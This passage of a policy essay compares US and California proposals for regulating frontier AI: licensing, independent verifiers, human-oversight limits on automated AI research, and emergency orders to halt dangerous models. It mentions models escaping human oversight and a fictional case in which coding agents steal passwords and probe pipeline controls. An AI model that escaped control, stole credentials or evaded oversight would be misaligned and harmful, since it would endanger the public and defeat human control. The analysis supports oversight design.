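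The scheme would still have given developers a commercial reason to improve safety, because one that invented a better safeguard could have set careless rivals back by months. Those rivals could not easily have called the safeguard impossible while a competitor was using it. But the scheme would also have given companies a shared reason not to be the first to adopt an expensive safeguard, which is a realistic concern in an industry with so few companies.

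A regulator can avoid the problem by setting a standard that doesn't depend on what any company has done. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), takes this approach. The regulator would treat developers' existing practice as evidence but could require more than has been proven feasible, because proven feasibility "informs the floor but does not cap it". Each new set of standards would also have to keep the public at least as safe as the last. However, the regulator might demand something no company yet knows how to do, and then every company would have to stop. Oldham's measure ruled out that outcome, but ARI accepts it for the most serious risks.

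### A licence before every release

Under Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, a model would normally stay off the market if the regulator did not respond, whereas Oldham's scheme would have allowed its release. A shortage of staff would therefore delay useful models under the Act, but would have let dangerous ones through under Oldham's scheme.

A licensing law can soften this by treating an application as approved if the regulator doesn't respond by a deadline. That would bring back the risk that applications go unread, and models nobody had reviewed would be officially licensed. Licensing also invites a First Amendment challenge, since a rule that requires permission in advance can restrain speech.

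The Trump administration currently combines voluntary reviews under the June executive order with direct intervention, an approach that Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalize. The administration restricted Anthropic's models in June and also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. ARI calls the result "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme" and writes in its later blueprint that the administration regularly prevents releases based on "unspecified criteria".

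ARI wants Congress to replace this practice with a statute, so it has reason to make the practice sound arbitrary. But no frontier AI statute sets a standard or time limit for these reviews, so a company asked to wait doesn't know which test result would satisfy the officials. If the government has only made a request, the company may also have no formal order to challenge in court. It may be legally free to release the model, but doing so would be risky after the June export directive against Anthropic.

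A licensing statute could therefore be more predictable for developers, even though it is formally stricter, because it could state what a company must file, who decides, and where the company can appeal. It would also give future administrations a permanent veto over releases, including administrations less careful than the one Schiff has in mind.

Congress could also authorize officials to block a model without requiring a licence for every model. A model could then be released unless an official acted in time. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on such a draft in September. It would give Washington power to block unsafe models, place a legal duty of care on AI companies, and override state AI laws.

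### Private verifiers under a public licence

The July FRONTIER Act requires the assessor to be licensed and sets up two outside checks. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the annual audit of a large frontier developer would establish only whether the company had followed its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year by following it. Very large developers must also hire a private verifier, called an IVO, which would judge whether the framework and the company's actual safeguards were good enough.

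An organization that wants to be an IVO would send the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security a plan describing its tests and metrics, the qualifications of its staff, how it would follow up on problems, and how it would keep its methods current. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. Expert panels on particular dangers could advise on the decision.

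Once hired, the IVO could access systems and unredacted records and speak to staff. It would report at least every six months, covering both the models the developer releases and its internal use of models. The IVO would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, and would have to disclose in it any limits on its access. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would refer the risk to the Secretary within 72 hours.

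The standard an IVO applies is a balance of benefit and danger. Safeguards are acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. On the simplest reading, the test is:

(probability of benefit × size of benefit) > (probability of catastrophe × size of catastrophe)

Suppose a model is certain to produce $100 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $20 billion, well below the benefits, so the model passes easily. Most people would be uneasy about a 1 percent chance of a disaster that large, but the bill's definition sets no upper limit on the risk. It also doesn't say whose benefits count or how to value a death, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

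A developer could release a new model without waiting for the IVO to review or approve it, as soon as it had published a report on the model's intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. If it released the model the day after an IVO report, nearly six months could pass before the IVO's next report, unless the IVO chose to report more often.

The start date also leaves a gap, because the duty to have an IVO would never begin if the Under Secretary never licensed one. A very large developer would need an IVO one year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for clients, or 90 days after the developer reached that size, whichever came later. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days allowed to write the licensing rules, the duty could not begin until about a year and a half after enactment. If no IVO was ever licensed, the Comptroller General could at least tell Congress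 in an annual report on the IVO market, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes in its summary.

The design's best feature is its rule for revoking licences. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if the models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer had failed to carry out. This would give IVOs a reason to put their criticisms on file with the government, even if doing so annoyed their clients.

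Anthropic's leaked draft bill would be looser. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and then periodically assess companies and their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). If registration means what it does elsewhere in this debate, the department would know who the evaluators were but would not have judged their competence.

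California has begun to build a similar profession with two new laws. State Senator McNerney's SB 813 covers IVOs that assess AI systems for safety and risk. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 covers auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and it sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to the Governor of California. For example, an IVO might assess whether a model could help with a cyberattack, while an auditor registered under AB 1405 might check whether the model's developer had met its legal duties.

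California has a framework for verifiers, but SB 53 still doesn't require frontier developers to hire an outside evaluator. The California report of November 2026 recommends such a requirement, and lawmakers took up the idea within weeks. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported on December 8 that the lawmakers want independent safety auditors stationed inside the companies building the most advanced models.

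### Government evaluators inside the company

Besides placing federal evaluators inside companies, the SAFE AI Act draft would require each model to meet government safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

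Hashim and his co-authors describe only the MONITOR Act as a licensing regime. This suggests that under the SAFE AI Act companies could release a model that met the standards unless the Secretary blocked it. Even so, the draft would put more of the burden on companies than current law does. Rep. Celeste Maloy, its Republican sponsor, said companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before a model is widely used, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

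The main difference between this draft and an ordinary product approval is testing before internal use. A company may run a new model on its own systems for months before selling access to it, and the model could escape control during that time. A licence that applied only to public release would come too late to prevent this. For this reason, in the September letter, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation had asked Congress for examination before internal deployment, citing models that had already escaped human oversight.

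Evaluators inside the company could see more, and sooner, than an IVO that visits every few months. They would need desks, computing power, security clearances or something similar, and the trust of engineers who might be wary of them. Building this staff could take much of the 18 months before most of the draft's measures begin.

### Limits on automated AI research

Every test so far applies to a finished or nearly finished model. If AI systems do most of the research on their successors, capabilities could change faster than any office can write tests for them. Hashim and his co-authors wrote that the SAFE AI Act is the first federal bill to address this directly. Under the bill, CAISI could make companies state and keep to limits on either how fast their models' capabilities grow or what goes into developing the models. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight".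 Hashim and his co-authors think these powers together would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on capability growth requires an agreed way to measure capability, so it would have the same problem with aging benchmarks as the initiative's 20 percent rule. A limit on inputs such as computing power is easier to check, but a better algorithm can produce a more capable model with the same hardware.

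Human oversight may be the most practical limit, because officials can measure it. ARI's blueprint lists suitable metrics, though it requires disclosure and sets no cap. Developers would report confidentially to the government every quarter what share of their computing power went to autonomous research and what share of the AI's output a human had examined. They would report any major change within four business days.

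ARI also says that for oversight to be meaningful, people must be able to step in before the AI's work becomes part of the company's research. They must have the information to judge whether that work is safe, and it must arrive slowly enough for them to check it properly.

If a laboratory's AI agents make 10,000 changes to its research code each week and its engineers can review 500, the engineers review 5 percent. If the agents double their output and the staff stays the same, the share falls to 2.5 percent. A rule requiring review of at least 5 percent would force the laboratory to hire more reviewers or slow its agents down. The regulator could therefore limit how fast the agents change the code without having to define intelligence or predict what the next model could do. The obvious way to cheat would be to approve changes without reading them, so examiners would also have to check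 the quality of the reviews.

The California report's proposed cap on recursive self-improvement is narrower than the SAFE AI Act's limits on growth, because the Governor of California's summary limits the term to a model that designs its successor "without human input". A company could argue that the cap didn't apply if one engineer approved each step. The Act's limits would apply whoever did the research, which would close that loophole but could also penalize a breakthrough made entirely by people.

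KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reported that California lawmakers introduced a package of bills on December 7 that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Oldham's initiative had been much milder on this point. Its interim rules treated enabling recursive self-improvement like any other capability expansion, so a certified company would have needed only to give 14 days' notice.

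Other federal proposals would start with measurement. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how AI systems research and develop later models, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Its sponsors were responding to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives. The signatories asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In a June policy blueprint, a frontier developer also proposed strengthening CAISI to measure recursive self-improvement (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

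Measuring first makes sense because a cap is hard to enforce without figures. But the companies hold these figures and have commercial reasons to keep them private. Unless a monitoring law compelled disclosure, it would give CAISI little information that it couldn't already guess.

### Who should do the checking

Dean Ball made an early case for private verification in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under his plan, the government would authorize and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers that chose to take part. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. That protection would give developers a reason to join, and the government would not have to run the tests itself.

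The July FRONTIER Act shows some practical advantages of private bodies. An IVO could change its tests as models changed, without waiting for a federal rulemaking. It could also subcontract part of an assessment to specialists, such as biological weapons experts, while remaining fully responsible for the result. And a private body isn't bound by government pay scales when it competes with AI companies for the few available experts.

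The government may also lack the capacity to certify models before release. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes CAISI as sidelined and short of money and talent. The July bill never mentions CAISI and gives nearly all the responsibilities to the new Under Secretary, but the essay expresses doubt that the new office would do better. A law that relied on an agency with these shortages to test every model might lead to long queues or superficial tests.

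ARI answers that there is no healthy market of private verifiers yet, and that nobody knows when or whether one will appear. It would therefore begin with government examiners. One group would test the models, and another would examine the company's safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve keeps standing teams on the largest banks. The first group could find that a model crossed a danger threshold and the company did nothing, while the second could find that the company never ran the tests it had promised.

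Private verifiers could later take over some of the work, separately in each risk area. Once the regulator certified that an area had enough good verifiers, the government and a verifier of the developer's choice would each examine every developer in that area. In the last phase, a second verifier, assigned by the government, would take over most of the government's examinations. The government would always continue to do some examinations, partly so that its staff could still tell good work from bad. Only the government would decide whether a company's framework was adequate, because ARI regards that as a public policy decision.

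ARI thinks the government can build the expertise, but concedes that it probably can't examine every developer and risk area continuously as their number grows. So the two sides mostly disagree about the order of events and about who makes the final judgment. Limited government capacity is also a weaker argument for IVOs than it seems. An Under Secretary who must find "every element" of an IVO's plan adequate needs staff who understand the tests, and an agency without the capacity to examine developers would struggle to examine IVOs too.

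### The company that pays its own assessor

A verifier that depends on a developer for its income has a reason to be lenient. The July bill's audit clause addresses the most obvious form of this problem by barring developers from tying an auditor's pay to the findings and barring either party from having a financial interest in the other. Anthropic's draft also forbids payment "contingent on the evaluations' results". For IVOs, the July bill leaves the details to rules on conflicts of interest and funding.

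These clauses don't stop a developer from switching verifiers. Northlight could pay a verifier a flat fee, receive a harsh report and hire a more lenient verifier the next year. It wouldn't have to explain the change, and every other verifier would notice it.

ARI's remedies address this more ordinary pressure. Developers would pay into a regulator-run fund that pays the verifiers. Verifiers would rotate between companies, and limits on job moves would give examiners less reason to hope for a job at a company they examine. In the last phase, the government would assign one of the two verifiers, so that verifier would not owe its selection to the developer. If the two verifiers' findings differed sharply, the regulator would investigate, and a verifier that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation. The July bill requires only one IVO per developer, so its regulator might have no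 second set of findings to compare.

ARI would also cap the share of a verifier's revenue that could come from any one developer, which would be difficult in so small an industry. A verifier with no other income would need at least four clients to meet a 25 percent cap. If six developers each hired one verifier, only one verifier could find enough clients, and it would have a monopoly. A looser cap would allow more competition but leave each verifier more dependent on its largest client. ARI sensibly says that the cap should reflect the market's size, but for the first few years this probably means a weak cap or verifiers that earn much of their income from other work.

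Ball and ARI are furthest apart on liability. Ball would attract developers to certification by protecting them from lawsuits, while ARI would give developers no immunity, whatever the examiners found. It might give verifiers limited protection at first, while the government was examining the same risks, but they would lose it once the public depended mainly on their work. Under Ball's plan, a developer with a mistaken certificate could escape some lawsuits over harm that the verifier should have foreseen. ARI's plan would leave the developer open to those lawsuits, but a certificate would offer companies so little that the plan would have to compel them to take part.

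## How an emergency order would work

Audits and certificates take weeks or months, which is too slow if a model already in use starts breaking into hospitals' computers. Most of the proposals, none of which is law, therefore add an emergency order. The July FRONTIER Act, a House bill, sets out the most detailed version, and the withdrawn California initiative has the next most detailed. Anthropic's draft bill, leaked in October, would make the government ask a judge first.

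### What counts as a catastrophe

Under the July bill, the Secretary of Commerce could act only against an "imminent catastrophic risk". The U.S. House of Representatives text starts from a catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in share prices doesn't count as lost property. The model must also do at least one of the following:

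- give help that isn't publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, and risks from lawful federal government activity.

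Whether the Secretary can act at all could depend on the words "single incident" in the bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state laws contained these words but the federal discussion draft of June 2026 did not. If a model's agents stole $200,000 from each of 10,000 small businesses, the total would be $2 billion, but the Secretary would have power over the model only if the thefts counted as a single incident. The bill doesn't explain how to count them.

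The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A risk can be present today even if the disaster is years away, so on a literal reading, the Secretary could stop any model that now carries a material risk of catastrophe. A court would probably require more than a present risk, because otherwise "imminent" would add almost nothing.

The California initiative applied the word to the harm itself. Under Oldham's interim definition, AI activity had to have directly caused one of these harms, or be "imminently likely" to do so:

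- 10 or more deaths;
- injuries that put 100 or more people in hospital;
- damage to critical infrastructure that would disrupt essential services for more than 100,000 Californians for over 24 hours;
- a compromise of election systems that affected vote counting, voter registration or certification.

A system operating outside human control also qualified if it posed an imminent risk of any of these. The commission would later have written its own definition. It could have set a lower threshold, and it would have had to also cover severe economic disruption.

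These numbers are far below the July bill's, but "directly cause" is a stricter test than "materially contribute". If a model gives a terrorist the missing steps for making a pathogen, the terrorist, not the model, directly causes the deaths. The July bill plainly covers that case, but the initiative's interim definition might not have. This is a serious flaw, because stopping models from helping people make biological weapons is one of the main reasons for having an emergency power.

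The initiative also let the commission act on an imminent loss of human control or active circumvention of safety controls, without requiring a minimum number of casualties. But its court review clause let a company challenge any emergency order for lack of substantial evidence of catastrophic harm, so an order against a model that had only disabled its monitoring might have failed.

### How an order begins under the July bill

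The Secretary would usually learn of a danger from an IVO or a developer. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it within 72 hours, but only the very largest developers have to hire IVOs. For the others, the main source would be the report that a developer must file within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that a "critical safety incident" has happened.

The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require no harm. These include unauthorized access to a model's weights and loss of control over a model. The essay objects that the government could "still only act on large events".

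Developers would have had to report many of the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke out of tests. The Secretary would not have had to wait for a disaster, because the trigger is a risk of harm. But the Secretary would have had to show that a small escape made a very large disaster foreseeable, and an escape that did little damage is weak evidence of that.

The first order is provisional. It requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists, and the Secretary can issue it before a technical assessment exists. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard, though the bill sets no minimum time for these steps. If the danger is too imminent for them, the Secretary can skip them but must explain why in writing and, promptly afterwards, offer the developer a chance to fix the problem.

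The order takes effect when the developer receives it. It can suspend or restrict training, release or internal use. For example, the Secretary could bar unvetted customers from using a model for biology, or allow a company's own AI agents to keep working only if they had no internet access. The order must describe the conduct that creates the risk, the restrictions, the deadline for complying and the conditions for lifting it. If a known fix would let the developer remove the danger, the order must describe that too, but the Secretary can stop a model even if no fix is known.

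Unless it provides otherwise, an emergency order also covers fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions of the stopped model, and any later model trained in substantial part on that model or its outputs. A company therefore can't avoid the order by changing the model slightly and renaming it. The order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. Someone who independently downloaded an open-weight model before the order isn't acting together with the developer, so the order would not apply to that copy.

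### From 45 days to 90 days and beyond

A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request an expedited hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must give the developer all the information behind the order and bears the burden of showing that it is supported by "adequate evidence," which the bill doesn't define. The bill also lets the Secretary choose the hearing officer, which gives the Secretary control over the first review of their own order.

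A developer gains by asking for a hearing early, because the order also lapses seven days after the Secretary's decision on the hearing. The order ends by day 38 if the developer asks on day 1, but can run the full 45 days if it waits until day 10. The Secretary gains nothing by delaying the decision, because the Secretary can't issue a final order without it, or a second provisional order against the same conduct unless the facts are materially different.

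A final order requires a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the finding must come with a technical assessment that applies them. This gives the Secretary an incentive not to publish methods, because no assessment is required without them. The Secretary must also consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, who heads the expert office, but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement.

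The final order lapses after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. The bill sets no limit on the number of renewals. To stop a model for a full year, the Secretary would need a provisional order, a final order and three renewals.

The Secretary must lift an order, wholly or in part, once the developer has met the order's conditions or the risk has passed. A developer can apply for this at any time, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days but can summarily reject a repeat application that contains nothing new.

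Unless the developer raises a constitutional claim, no court can review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one. The developer can then sue only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within 10 days. The model stays off unless the court orders otherwise. The judge can overturn the order if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Under this standard, the judge considers whether the Secretary reasoned sensibly from the evidence and can't overturn the order just for disagreeing with it. A company could therefore lose 45 days of business before a judge considered whether the danger was real.

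The public would also learn of orders late. Congress must get a copy of every order within three days, but the Secretary has to publish only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. Customers would notice if a popular model disappeared, but an order against internal use could stay out of public view for more than six weeks.

In exchange for this power, the bill would bar every federal official, including the president, from restricting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. A developer could sue to block any attempt to bypass it. This protects against improvised orders, but the protection depends on the reason the government gives. An official who restricted a model to keep it from foreign users, for example, could argue that the ban didn't apply.

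### What the newer federal bills change

Rep. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act keeps a power to block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. The main change for emergencies is that the bill no longer overrides stronger state laws, so a state could demand fuller incident reports and have its own grounds for acting. Hashim and colleagues describe no time limits, evidence standard or court procedure for the revised bill, so the 45- and 90-day limits may not have survived.

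The same caution applies to the other two December proposals. The emergency power in the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would take effect long before most of its testing rules, so the Secretary would at first have to rely on voluntary testing agreements, reports that companies file under state laws, and whistleblowers. That is little evidence on which to stop a major product, and a careful Secretary might hesitate to use the power.

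The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, would require licences, but an emergency power would still matter for a model that passed its review and later proved dangerous, or for one that a company was running internally.

Senator John Kennedy prepared an AI "kill switch" bill in September, but senators did not expect it or two rival bills to advance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

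### California's two versions

The initiative would have let its commission issue a shorter order, with immediate effect and without notice, if there was "substantial evidence" of one of the triggers. In US law, substantial evidence usually means enough for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, even if another reasonable person might not.

The order expired after 14 days unless the commission held an evidentiary hearing and issued written findings. It could then extend the order for "up to sixty (60) days". The text doesn't specify whether those 60 days included the first 14. It provided for no second extension and listed no conditions for lifting the order early.

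Oldham let the commission act before a hearing, but a company could go to court immediately and, if it asked, get a first hearing within 72 hours of filing. It could dispute the evidence and argue that the order was unconstitutional or broader than necessary. Oldham also limited the commission's orders to activity that took place in California, directly affected users there, or relied on staff or facilities there. A company might have had to cut off users in Los Angeles while continuing to serve users in Chicago.

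The California report of November 2026, which makes recommendations and is not law, treats the order more as a last resort. The state's shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters story. A cooperative company would keep control of its response. A company that tries to contain its model and fails is a harder case, because it hasn't refused but the public is in just as much danger. A statute would therefore need to cover failure as well as refusal.

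The report also proposes shortening the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and requiring developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. Both changes matter as much as the order itself. Under the current deadline, the state might not learn that a model had escaped until two weeks later.

### Asking a judge first

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The News International reports that the draft sets much the same threshold as the July bill: an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its creator's control. An outside evaluator who found such a threat would have 72 hours to tell the department.

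According to Hashim, the department would have to make its own detailed case instead of relying on the evaluator's warning alone, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The July bill's test is much easier for the government to meet, because the judge checks only whether the Secretary's reasoning was sound.

Anthropic had a recent reason to want a judge involved, because the June export restrictions had halted access to two of its models. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Hashim describes the draft as the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted. He quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic fears rules against itself more than it fears a government too weak to enforce rules against everyone. An Anthropic spokesperson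 called the policies "sensible" and said they matched the company's published framework.

An official can misjudge a danger or use a safety power to punish a company for its politics, and customers who leave during a long suspension may not return. These risks are a better argument for involving a judge than self-interest is, because a judge has no department to defend and no stake in the rivalry between AI companies.

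Hashim objects that the draft arguably makes it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The government can already use other tools, as it did in June, and courts may be able to issue orders under existing law. The draft would bar every other federal department, agency and officer from suspending a model, and would bar state legislatures and courts from doing so on catastrophic-risk grounds, so nobody else could act if one judge in Washington wasn't persuaded.

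I would give the most weight to those bans and less to the judge's role. Federal judges can act within hours when they have to, and a clear statute would help a government that now has to stretch laws written for other purposes. But the draft would remove the alternatives even when the new route failed. The July bill also closes the other federal routes, but it gives the Secretary a fast route in return and, as Hashim notes, doesn't stop the states from suspending a model.

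The quality of the evidence is another problem. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects them to compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. The department might then have to argue its case before a demanding judge with a weak report, against a company that knows far more about the model.

In the table, a dash marks a term that neither Hashim nor The News International describes.

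| Part of the order | July FRONTIER Act (bill) | California initiative (withdrawn) | Anthropic's draft (under revision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Catastrophic harm (at first, 10 deaths or similar), loss of control, or circumvention of safety controls | Imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
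| Evidence | Preliminary determination, then a written finding | Substantial evidence | Detailed case that persuades a judge |
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Seven-member commission | Federal judge, at the department's request |
| Notice | Required unless there is no time | Not required | — |
| What it can stop | Training, release or internal use | Activity in California or affecting its users | Release or use |
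| First period | Up to 45 days | 14 days | — |
| Extension | 90-day final order, renewable without limit on fresh findings | Up to 60 days, after a hearing | — |
| Court review | After the final order; one court | First hearing within 72 hours of filing | Before any order; one court |
| Lifting it | Required once conditions are met or the risk has passed | No conditions listed | — |

### One incident under three designs

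Eastmark, Northlight's fictional rival, is now large enough to need an IVO. Its coding agents have moved stolen passwords to rented servers and are using the passwords to explore the control systems of three gas pipelines. The agents still need Eastmark's computers to run the model, so Eastmark can stop them by shutting the model down. The company insists that the agents are harmless and refuses to do so.

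In this example, an outside evaluator identifies the danger on day 0 and takes the full 72 hours to report it. The example assumes that the California commission hears on the same day, although the initiative set no such deadline. It also assumes that under Anthropic's draft the department needs three days to write its petition and the judge needs six days to decide.

| Day | July FRONTIER Act | California initiative | Anthropic's draft |
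|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Secretary issues a provisional order without notice; model stops | Commission issues an order; model stops | Department learns of the danger; model keeps running |
| 4 | | Eastmark sues and asks for a quick hearing | |
| 6 | Last day to send Congress a copy | | Department files its petition |
| 7 | | Last day for the first court hearing | |
| 12 | | | Judge orders a suspension; model stops |
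| 13 | Eastmark requests a hearing on the last possible day | | |
| 17 | | Order expires unless the commission has extended it | |
| 43 | Last day for the Secretary's decision | | |
| 47 | Secretary issues a final order; Eastmark can now sue | | |
| 63 or 77 | | Extended order expires, depending on how the 60 days run | |
| 137 | Final order expires unless the Secretary renews it | | |

Anthropic's draft gives the agents nine more days to work on the pipelines than the other two designs do. If they need a week to gain control of a pipeline, the judge's order comes too late.

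Now suppose the evaluator made a mistake, and the agents were doing an authorized security test for the pipeline companies. Under Anthropic's draft, Eastmark could explain this to the judge before losing any customers. Under the initiative, Eastmark would reach a judge within four days of the order. Under the July bill, it could apply to the Secretary on day 4 and get an answer by day 18. If the Secretary refused to admit the mistake, Eastmark could not sue until day 47.

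The initiative handles this incident best, even though an amateur wrote it. Its order stops the model as quickly as the July bill's, and a judge reviews the case almost as soon as under Anthropic's draft. Congress could amend the July bill to require a court hearing within 72 hours without delaying the first order. Three days is very little time to examine technical evidence, so the judge might at first catch only obvious mistakes or abuses. But companies most need a judge in those cases.

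### When stopping a model is worth the cost

A legal trigger determines whether an official may stop a model, but not whether doing so is wise. A simple test compares the expected harm that an order prevents with the cost of the order:

p × L × r > C

Here p is the probability of the disaster if nobody acts, L is the loss it would cause, r is the share of the risk that the order removes, and C is the cost of stopping the model.

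Suppose a suspension costs Eastmark and its customers $20 million a day. A 45-day order then costs $900 million. Suppose also that it removes 80 percent of the risk, so r is 0.8. Dividing C by L × r gives the probability above which the order is worth its cost:

| Loss if the disaster happens | Probability above which the order pays |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | Never: the result is 112.5%, and no probability can exceed 100% |
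| $10 billion | 11.25% |
| $100 billion | 1.125% |
| $1 trillion | 0.1125% |

In the first case, the order would cost $900 million and prevent at most $800 million of harm. A full stop can therefore do more economic harm than good and still be lawful under the July bill, whose threshold is just above $1 billion.

The result changes if the Secretary only cuts the agents off from the internet. The cost might fall to $90 million and the share of risk removed to 60 percent. This narrower order would be worth its cost if the probability of a $1 billion loss was above 15 percent. The power to restrict part of a model's use is therefore one of the July bill's most valuable features.

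The test can also be used to estimate the cost of waiting for a judge. With a 2 percent chance of a $100 billion disaster, the order prevents $1.6 billion in expected harm. If the danger is spread evenly over the 45 days, each day of waiting allows about $36 million in expected harm and avoids $20 million in lost business, so a nine-day wait has a net cost of about $140 million. If half of the danger falls within those nine days, the net cost rises to about $620 million. Waiting for a judge is therefore tolerable when the danger is slow but very expensive when it is fast, unless the judge prevents many mistaken orders.

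None of these texts requires the decision-maker to weigh the harm of stopping a model against the harm of leaving it running. The July bill requires the Secretary to find a grave enough risk, but not to consider the harm of stopping the model. Anthropic's draft directs the judge to weigh that harm but, as its critics noted, not the harm of leaving the model running.

The formula depends on p, which nobody can measure for a new kind of model. Two competent experts might put it at 0.1 percent and 5 percent, and for a $100 billion loss, those estimates lead to opposite decisions. The formula also requires a dollar value for human lives. At $13 million a life, 51 deaths come to $663 million, so the formula would not justify a $900 million order to prevent them even if the deaths were otherwise certain. Many people would reject that answer. If L includes human extinction, almost any probability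 justifies almost any order.

Stopping a model can also create danger. Hospitals may depend on it, and security teams may be using it to repair software before attackers find the flaws. In principle these harms belong in C, but an official with a few hours to decide would struggle to count them. A pause also gives engineers time to find out whether the model is actually dangerous, and the formula leaves out the value of that knowledge.

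If an honest incident report led to a $900 million suspension, the next company might interpret its reporting duty as narrowly as its lawyers allowed. An official who wanted to keep receiving reports would therefore have reason to choose the narrowest order that dealt with the danger, and to lift it promptly once the company had fixed the problem.

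## Emergency powers in aviation, nuclear power, finance and other industries

Federal officials can already ground a type of airplane, empty a mine or suspend trading in a company's shares without holding a hearing first. Some of these powers are decades old. Some agencies can issue an order and defend it later, while others must persuade a judge before they can halt an activity. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) normally sues, but it can issue its own order if a lawsuit would take too long.

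### Agencies that act first

The U.S. Code's *Regulations and orders* section on aviation gives the Administrator of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) very wide discretion. To issue an order without notice, the Administrator only has to be "of the opinion that an emergency exists" in air safety and requires immediate action. The statute sets no minimum number of deaths and no end date for the order, though the Administrator must immediately begin a proceeding about the emergency.

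The FAA can also suspend or revoke the certificate that a pilot or airline needs to fly, with immediate effect in an emergency. The holder can appeal to a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Under the U.S. Code's *Amendments, modifications, suspensions, and revocations of certificates* section, the holder has 48 hours to dispute the emergency, and the Board has five days to rule. If the Board finds no emergency, the order has no effect while the main appeal continues. The Board can reject the FAA's findings of fact and must decide the appeal within 60 days. According to the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals* page, the Board will hold a hearing within 30 days unless the holder waives the deadline.

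Congress added the five-day review after the FAA revoked the medical certificate of Bob Hoover, a well-known aerobatic pilot, and caused a public outcry. *The "Hoover Dam"*, an article on the aviation news site AVweb, questioned whether the review, though quick, achieves much, because the Board considers a narrow question and defers to the FAA.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can make an order immediately effective if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if a violation was willful. Under the NRC's *Orders* section in the Code of Federal Regulations, a company that receives such an order can ask a presiding officer to lift its immediate effect because the order lacks "adequate evidence", which the rule contrasts with "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The company must first produce some evidence that the order is unfounded, and the NRC's staff must then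 persuade the officer that the evidence for the order is adequate. The NRC (2015) amended the rule to make this burden clear. The July FRONTIER Act, a House bill, also uses the phrase "adequate evidence" but does not define it.

The officer can't pause the order while considering the challenge. Even if the company wins, the order stays in force until the commissioners decide what to do. A company with a good case could therefore remain shut down while it waits for the agency that issued the order to decide.

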